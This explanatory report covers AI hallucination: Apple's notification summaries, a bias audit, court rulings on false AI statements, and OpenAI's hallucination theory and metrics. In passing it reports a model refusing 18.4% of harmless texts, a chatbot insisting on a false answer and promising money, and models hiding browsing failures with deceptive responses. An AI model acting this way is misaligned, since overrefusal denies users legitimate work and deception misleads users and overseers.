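Apple collects some usage data but says the data contains nothing about the content of a request or the result. This benefits users, because the alerts include private messages and emails. It also means that Apple cannot look for hallucinations by sampling real outputs. Apple says it learns about faults and usage in two other ways.

The first is a tool called Report a Concern, which lets users send Apple a bad summary. According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy*, a report can include messages, emails, the device model, the operating system and the AI model version. Apple can use the AI model version to check whether complaints rose after an update. Apple says it evaluates the feedback and may use it to train models. As of January 2025, it had not disclosed how many reports it had received about the summaries.

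The feature is meant to save people from reading every alert, but someone who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt or report it. The news errors became public because they involved famous people and readers could compare them with widely available stories. Publishers still could not easily check what their readers saw, because the model summarises whatever combination of alerts each phone has received. The sender of a private message never sees the recipient's summary.

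The second method uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to what each device reports so that Apple can estimate totals without learning what any one device contains. To apply this to summaries, according to MacRumors, Apple writes artificial emails on common subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis, and turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Devices whose owners have opted in compare these with real emails, and Apple learns which artificial ones are most typical. It can then test its models on realistic text without collecting anyone's mail.

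That tells Apple what people write about, but not whether the model summarised it correctly. In principle, the same technique could count errors. A second model on the phone could compare each summary with its alerts, and the phone could report a noisy yes or no. Suppose each phone tosses a coin, reports truthfully whether it found an error that day if the coin lands heads, and otherwise answers at random. If *r* is the true share of phones with an error, the share answering yes will be, on average,

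0.25 + 0.5*r*.

Apple could subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.5 to recover *r*, while a yes from any one phone would be very weak evidence of an error on that phone. But measuring rare errors this way would take an enormous number of phones. If one phone in 1,000 had an error, about 100,000 truthful reports would estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. With the coin tosses, Apple would need about 75 million. Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices, so Apple might be able to estimate an overall rate, but not a separate rate for a small language group. Real systems use other kinds of noise, and the second model would make mistakes too.

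### Testing the model from outside

Apple lets app developers use its on-device model, and auditors can use the same access. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published a test of social bias on 12 February 2026. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gives the main results, and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the design.

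To test how the model treated ethnicity, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the protagonist's stated ethnicity. The model summarised each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries in all. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the protagonist was white, compared with 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian protagonists.

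A second test used more than 70,000 scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. A correct summary would have left this open, but the model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of cases. Of those assignments, 67% followed gender stereotypes, such as making the surgeon "he" and the nurse "she". About 52% of all scenarios therefore produced a stereotyped claim that the text did not support. Random guessing would have matched the stereotype about half the time, so the 77% mostly measures hallucination, and the amount by which the 67% exceeds half measures bias.

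The third test used 900 ambiguous scenarios to cover other social traits. In one, two clients, one of them gay, took a medical test, and the text did not say whose result was positive. The model attributed the positive result to the gay client. It invented links like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third the size, invented links in 6% of the scenarios, and 59% of them followed a stereotype. The gap between 15% and 6% is too large to be chance, but the difference in stereotyping is weaker evidence because it rests on only about 135 and 54 invented links, if each scenario ran once.

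The audit is good evidence that the model fills gaps with stereotypes, but it doesn't show how often iPhone users see this. AppleInsider points out that the texts were artificial. It considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, since real messages may contain fewer of them. A reader who knows both people may also easily tell which one a pronoun refers to.

It is also unclear how closely the tested model matches the one used in the feature. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, developers get the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence. However, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) note in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* that Apple also has private adapters, which specialise the model for tasks such as summarising and which developers cannot use. An adapter could reduce or increase the bias. An auditor could test what users see by sending test alerts to a real iPhone and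 photographing the lock screen, though this would be slow. The AI Forensics results also predate the iOS 27 models.

Pandey and colleagues ran their own test of the developers' version on 310 emails, news items and technical texts. A grader judged 86.2% of its summaries grounded, the best result among four small models, although nobody checked the grader's judgements by hand. The model also refused to summarise 18.4% of the texts, all of them harmless, while the other three refused none.

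### Withdrawing the feature or labelling it

Labels address one of the two harms in the BBC's complaint. A caption that reads "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" tells readers that the BBC did not write the line, which gives its reputation some protection. It doesn't make the line true. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, objected that labels only transfer responsibility to users, who would have to check the news for themselves. (Whether a warning reduces a company's legal responsibility is a separate question.)

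The objection is strong because the label is the same on every summary, so it doesn't show users which ones to doubt. If Christoffel had received 20 summaries a day in iOS 18, he would have had to check 140 to find his one weekly error, and by then he would have read all the original alerts. The wording may not help either. In a study of answers rather than summaries, Pandey and colleagues took about 3,000 confident short answers to factual questions and tried to separate right from wrong using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging. Their classifier scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence didn't help, averaging almost 99% whether or not the answer was correct.

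Withdrawing the summaries stops the errors, and users lose little in the case of news because they still get the publisher's own short headline. They would lose more without summaries of long group chats. Reporters Without Borders wanted news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no current model could meet. A published error rate, measured on real alerts and checked by people, would have been a more practical condition for bringing them back.

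The app category for which Apple suspended summaries was also a poor match for the risk. 9to5Mac found that the suspension covered Disney+, Shazam and Apple's Music app, probably because Apple used broad app categories. Apple kept summarizing personal messages, with the summaries in italics and a warning in Settings, though a false summary of a friend's medical result could do more harm than one about a darts final. Unlike news publishers, the people in private messages mostly could not document errors and complain publicly.

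Apple could instead withhold individual summaries that look unreliable and show the original alerts. Pandey and colleagues tried a version of this on factual questions. They asked the model each question five times and accepted an answer only if the five agreed closely enough. Confident false answers fell from 57.3% to 4.9%, but the model answered only 28.2% of the questions. Withholding that many responses would be easier to accept for notifications, since users would still see the full text, but producing each summary five times would use more battery. The method would also miss errors that the model makes consistently, such as always assuming that the surgeon is a man.

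## Court rulings on false statements by AI features

Apple's warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning helps careful readers and could also matter in court. Judges have disagreed about how much such warnings count. In Germany, Google lost a case over false claims in an AI Overview. OpenAI and a Chinese chatbot developer won their cases, partly because they had warned users. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The four cases arose under different laws and none reached a country's highest court, so they are better evidence of which facts matter to judges than of any settled rule.

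### The Munich judgment

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested the second word to people who typed the name. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's AI overview began with "yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers on how to resist payment demands. In another search six days later, the overview added an accusation that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

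The system had apparently confused the publishing house and its subsidiary with other businesses. None of the linked pages connected the two publishers to those businesses. One link led to a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on 2 February, by post and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overview eventually changed, and a later version included a note telling readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued in court that this revision, which it attributed to machine learning, met its duty to check.

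Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes two relevant categories of responsibility in German law. A direct interferer causes harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that somebody else causes. Courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, so they have to act only once somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. Google said that it was an indirect interferer because the overview only displayed other people's information.

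The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview reworded the search results, put them under headings that the linked pages did not use, and made claims that none of those pages contained. Google had also introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

The judges then considered why Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines. That court had reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet at all, and that a search engine cannot investigate every page it links to. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI overviews, because ordinary links already make the web usable and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. They also reasoned that requiring Google to remove only obvious violations would leave a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because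 those websites had never made the claims.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but said it did not remove liability. German press law holds publishers responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews also read as complete answers and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

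PPC Land reports that Google also relied on the label identifying the overview as AI-generated, but the judgment records no such argument. Such a label discloses how the text was made without warning that it may be false. The court therefore did not decide whether a prominent warning about errors would have helped Google.

The injunction prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. For each violation, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order members of Google's management detained for up to six months. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. The publishers had not requested damages, and the court awarded none.

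The order covers the claims, and the judges said they did not need to specify a search query to define its scope. Removing the overview for one exact query, as Google did with the liver tests, would therefore probably not be enough if another wording produced the same accusations. The disappearance of the original text did not help Google, because the company had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its system would produce the claims again.

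The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and the court did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The court also refused to ban a statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in either overview. This looks like a mistake, because the last lines of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, use almost those words.

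### Google's appeal and the other German rulings

Google responded that overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web and that the overwhelming majority are accurate (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). On 12 June, Google announced that it would appeal. A spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way overviews work in general (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*, 2026). That describes the facts fairly, but much of the court's reasoning would apply to any overview that makes a claim that is not in its sources.

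The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction from a first-instance court, and other German judges have seen the issue differently. On 1 June, four days after it, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims about AI-generated search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the Berlin judges thought users would understand the text as a summary of other people's websites, and described Google as providing the technical framework.

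The two decisions may be compatible, because whether a summary counts as a company's advertising is a different question from whether the company must stop a false accusation. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are broadly in line with the Munich decision, though Google won the Frankfurt case because the court did not consider the overview false when read as a whole. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the disagreement.

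### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint available online. The chatbot falsely described it as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first to allege defamation by a chatbot.

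The judge ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he also admitted he had not believed the output.

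Even if the statement had been defamatory, Walters would have lost. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge also found no proof of negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes, but the judge considered this to be liability without fault. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

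The ruling gives disclaimers only limited support, because the only known reader had seen warnings in the same conversation and had good reason to doubt the answer. If the summary had been about a private person, and an employer had believed it and cancelled that person's contract, the plaintiff would normally not have to prove actual malice and could show both a misled reader and a measurable loss. PPC Land mentions a pending case of this kind, a lawsuit by the solar company Wolf River Electric over Google's false output about an attorney general's lawsuit that did not exist.

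### The Hangzhou campus case

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang used a Chinese chatbot to look up a university for his sibling's college application, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that when Liang tried to correct the chatbot, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

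The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. It treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, Sixth Tone reports. Product liability can apply without fault, but for a service Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the mistake had caused actual harm. He could not prove either. The developer had displayed warnings about the limits of AI output. To reduce errors, its system also looked up sources before answering, as Google's does. Liang had not shown that the false campus information had harmed him or his sibling.

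The judges also held that the promise of compensation did not bind the developer, since a chatbot has no authority to make contracts and the company had not adopted the offer. That seems right for a bet that no reasonable user would expect a company to honour, but less obviously right for a promise about the company's own products.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, considered a promise made by the airline's website chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real rule, that the airline did not grant reductions after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time,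 but the airline refused.

When the customer sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it was not responsible for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website.

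The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers reasonable care, had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt to overpay. The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not excuse the error, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages and about C$160 in interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision may not concern generative AI. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a scripted chatbot that gave wrong answers.

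### What the outcomes depended on

| Case | Whose statement? | Warning about errors | After notice | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Google's own | None in the overviews | Similar overview eight days later | Damage to reputation; no need to prove lost sales | Injunction |
| Georgia | Did not decide the case | Repeated warnings to the reader | Walters never asked for a correction | None; Walters conceded this | OpenAI won |
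| Hangzhou | A service by the developer, whom the promise did not bind | Displayed to users | Chatbot repeated the error to the user | None shown | Developer won |
| British Columbia | Air Canada's own | Only a link to the correct rule | Airline admitted the error but refused a refund | Overpaid fare | Compensation |

Warnings helped defendants most when the plaintiff had to show that somebody reasonably believed the output. They are less useful against a person or company that the output describes. Liang had used the chatbot and seen its warnings, but the Munich publishers had no such contact with the overview, and a warning to its readers would not necessarily have stopped those readers from avoiding the publishers. Companies should therefore place warnings next to the answers they apply to and test whether people understand them, and should not expect a sentence in the terms of service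 to settle a defamation claim.

**Notice** probably matters more for day-to-day work after launch. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check a statement before anyone complained, but once the publishers had complained, it expected Google to compare the overview with its sources even if the violation was not obvious. Grünecker suggests this duty may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement it was. A company needs a complaint channel that accepts reports from people who are not its users, and staff who can suppress an answer while they investigate. The staff should then search for the same claim under other wordings. Google's form does not appear to have led to such a search by 10 February.

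The company also needs records of its AI feature's answers. Google would not confirm that the two overviews had appeared, so the publishers relied on emails with saved copies and a printout of a results page, which the court accepted. A useful record would contain the query, the time, the full answer, the model version and the text of the linked pages at that time. Without it, a company cannot challenge a fake screenshot or find the cause of a real error. Apple could not keep such records of its notification summaries without collecting people's messages.

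Safeguards helped OpenAI and the Hangzhou developer because the courts in those cases considered whether the company had been careless. Carelessness was irrelevant to the injunction in Munich, but the lack of checks still counted against Google. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it offered customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges said that anonymous reviews do not prove their own contents, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims at all. A groundedness check could have caught the invented connection with other companies, but not an accusation copied from a review.

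The clearest difference between Moffatt's claim and Liang's is harm. Both sued over a chatbot's factual error, but only Moffatt could point to a loss, the higher fare he had paid. After an error, a company that keeps records can look for people who may have lost money and compensate them before they complain. The Munich publishers did not have to calculate a loss because they wanted only to stop the statements. If they had sought damages under the same part of the German civil code, they would normally have had to prove fault as well as loss.

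### Should companies be liable without fault?

The main argument against strict liability, which applies even to a company that took reasonable care, is that it could lead companies to remove useful features. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Grünecker argues that because systems write answers in response to each query, a company liable for every false sentence might block far more than the false ones. At the Munich hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had not substantiated this.

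The opposing argument is that only the provider can check the output properly. A business can search for its own name, but it cannot see which answers other people received or which passages the model used, so it may never learn why customers stopped calling. The provider has, or could have, this information, and it chose to publish the answer.

However, it is easier to check whether an answer's sources support it than whether it is true. Google can automatically establish that no linked page connects two companies, but it cannot easily find out whether they are connected, and in the Munich case it said that it did not know. A duty to compare answers with their sources is therefore reasonable, but a duty to guarantee that every answer is true would be very hard to meet, given that about 9% of overviews were wrong in Oumi's test.

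Holding a company liable only after it is notified of a false statement avoids much of this problem, and both the Munich and Berlin approaches allow for it. But it does nothing about harm done before the first complaint. Google could reduce that harm by applying stricter checks to answers that accuse a named person or business, and by showing only links when the evidence for an accusation is weak. This would remove some accurate warnings about scams from the AI answers, although people could still find them in the ordinary search results.

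## How OpenAI counts ChatGPT's factual errors

The auditors who tested Google's overviews had to guess which questions people really ask, but OpenAI can study a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. In August 2025 it published an estimate of how often ChatGPT's answers to realistic requests contain a serious factual error. The estimate appeared in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known faults at release. OpenAI's cards from the second half of 2026 report a different measurement, which is less useful for judging how far to trust an ordinary answer.

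Error rates also depend on how the tester counts "I don't know". Researchers at OpenAI have argued that the usual way of counting it is one reason models still hallucinate.

### Why models produce false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the text were true. Three of the four researchers who wrote the paper work at OpenAI.

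They compare writing true statements with a simpler task, recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the (true) training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Treat a statement as accepted if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Then

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of the test misjudged − small corrections.

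Suppose there are a million possible falsehoods, so the cut-off is one in a million. If the model accepts 4% of the falsehoods and rejects 20% of the true statements, it misclassifies 12% of the test. The 40,000 falsehoods it accepts each have a probability above one in a million, so together they make up more than 4% of what the model writes.

The rejected truths also lead to false output, though less directly. They make up 20% of the training text, and pretraining pushes a model to roughly match the text's share of probability on each side of the cut-off. About 20% of the model's output therefore falls below the cut-off. Hardly any of that output can be true, because relatively few statements are true and each true one below the cut-off has a tiny probability. Adding the two parts gives at least 24%, or twice 12%. The corrections allow for the few truths below the cut-off and for the model's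 imperfect match to the text.

Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are the hardest to recognize. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and models rarely get it wrong, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model just after pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

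The link between the two percentages comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a text, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for those people too, and it will have to invent them. The formal guarantee, which is a minimum error rate, is weaker for small collections. With a singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) of 20% and an otherwise ideal model, the minimum is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

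Some errors have other causes. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer isn't a rare fact, but models process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. A related model that spells the word out before answering gets it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

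Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues think standard tests help explain why some remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a birthday therefore scores better on average by guessing, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, than by abstaining. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but might still score an abstention below an answer containing a hallucination.

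They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have long used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

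OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two small models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Ordinary marking, which counts only correct answers, puts the older model slightly ahead. With *t* = 0.5, each wrong answer loses one point, so the newer model scores 22 − 26 = −4 points per 100 questions and the older one scores 24 − 75 = −51.

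The older model keeps its lead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points, so almost any penalty reverses the ranking. But both scores are negative, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both models with a score of zero. This calculation applies the penalty to answers already given, and either model might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated the rule.

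### Objections to the account

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, where the result about once-seen facts originated. That framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it copied one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper lets the researcher decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues reply that flawed text should only raise the error rate.

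The proof also covers only models fresh from pretraining, so it can't predict the error rate of a released product like ChatGPT, which has had much more training. Kalai and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover later training, and use this to reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Rare facts also explain little about some of the errors described earlier. Apple's model was given the alert about Luigi Mangione and still got the story wrong. Under the theory, this could be the result of a poor model, which is probably right, but Apple can't tell from that what to fix.

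Guessing is plainly the best strategy under ordinary marking, so the argument about tests is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much hallucination the marking causes. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of SimpleQA while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer can increase abstention without waiting for benchmarks to change. OpenAI has also been slow to follow its own advice. Its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, still lists plain percentage scores on versions of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

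The proposed rule also has a practical weakness, because it works only if the model has a good estimate of its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reprint results for GPT-4 in which its confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training. Apple's small model, whose stated confidence averaged almost 99%, would answer nearly every question at any of the thresholds above.

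### What "hallucination rate" means

When a test has three possible outcomes, the hallucination rate can be calculated in at least three ways. The table shows three such rates for four models, based on the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the models had no web access.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% | 55% | 54% |
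| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% | 40% | 46% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% | 89% | 100% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% | 42% | 46% |

OpenAI uses the first of these rates in the card. By that measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the best of the four models. But a user who has just received an answer should care more about the share of attempted answers that are wrong, and the larger gpt-5-thinking does better on that measure. When gpt-5-thinking did not answer a question correctly, it guessed instead of abstaining 89% of the time. OpenAI's published example is flattering because the small model had changed far more than the main one.

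A model that guesses less readily can still give more wrong answers in total, so comparing models also requires their accuracy figures. A model that is right on 80% of questions and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. One that is right on 30% and guesses wrong on a fifth of the rest is wrong on 14%.

### The August 2025 measurement

SimpleQA's short, obscure questions are not much like ordinary chatbot use. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI therefore tested four models, with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Two of them, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other two, gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o, are faster. An automated grader with web access then checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. The results below come from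 a chart OpenAI published.

| Model | Responses with a major error | Claims with any error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 22.0% | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.8 |

Together, the last two columns imply an average of about one wrong claim in every three responses from gpt-5-thinking and slightly more than one per response from o3. gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o partly by making about 16% fewer claims per response, but that reduction is too small to explain all of the 44% drop in responses with a major error.

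To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. If fewer than 13% of claims are wrong, the 25% disagreement rate is larger than the error rate OpenAI wanted to measure, unless the company deliberately chose doubtful claims for the check. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to be more accurate and had found errors that the people missed. This is plausible, since the grader can search the web. But OpenAI does not give separate rates for missed errors and false alarms, so outsiders cannot correct the 4.8% figure the way auditors corrected their figures for Google. The check also could not find errors in claims that the grader had failed to extract.

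The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more trustworthy than either rate alone. If the grader produced false positives equally often for both models, removing them would increase the ratio between 22.0% and 4.8%. The improvement would be smaller than it appears only if the grader missed more of the new model's errors, for instance because they were subtler.

OpenAI was still publishing rates of this kind on 11 December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2. The news site Aigazine reported that on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. If so, ChatGPT became less accurate with GPT-5.1, then more accurate with GPT-5.2 than it had been with GPT-5.

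The GPT-5 figure in that comparison was 4.8% in August. Its share of incorrect claims moved in the opposite direction, falling from 4.5% to 1.1%. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the counting rules, so rates from different cards don't form a trend.

### Testing on conversations that users flagged

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting a different test. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and ran newer models on the conversations. It then measured whether each new response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged.

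GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors. A model can avoid a flagged error and make a new one in the same answer, and only the first measurement would count the new one. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on the same kind of test, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

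OpenAI warns in both cards that these are especially error-prone cases, so neither measurement is an everyday error rate. If a model made a factual error in 5% of a million conversations and users flagged one in every hundred of those errors, the test would contain 500 conversations, all with errors. A new model that was no better overall might fail on half of them, because many are about difficult subjects. To work out the 5% rate from that 50%, a reader would need to know how often people notice and report errors, and nobody knows this for hallucinations. Users would also flag few convincing falsehoods, so the test would contain hardly any.

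The comparison may also favour the newer model. If the flagged conversations came mostly from users of the model it replaced, the test is a collection of that model's failures. Some of these happened by chance and would disappear when OpenAI reran the old model, which it does by testing both versions. Others reflect the old model's particular weaknesses, and any replacement with different weaknesses would look better on them.

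The test is still useful. Users chose the cases, so the errors mattered to someone, and the second measurement directly checks whether a known fault has come back. But OpenAI would also need the older kind of test to show whether ChatGPT had become more accurate in general. In the July card, OpenAI did use a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would fabricate facts in ordinary traffic, but it warned that its grader for that category was imprecise.

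Two system cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list the flagged conversations as their only test of hallucination. The system cards from July to October therefore gave no newer figure to replace the 4.8%. Any later change might appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports a result of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's hallucination rate, without explaining what the figure was a percentage of. Nothing OpenAI has published about the benchmark supports comparing the 4.2% with the 4.8% from 2025 and concluding that little had changed in a year.

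The published figures also changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of the post to show that Astra's figure went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. For a few hours, this increased Astra's advantage from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A variation of a few points is a serious problem when the figure is only 2% or 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

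### What reduces the errors, and what it costs

Web browsing probably helps most with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 without search was wrong about three times as often as the overviews that used it with search, though the two tests were not identical. But browsing also brings in mistakes from the web and text that people have planted there. Many requests that reach OpenAI's models through other companies' software don't use browsing.

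Browsing can also fail, and the model's response may then hide the failure. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of tests and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish, so this test was similar to its training.

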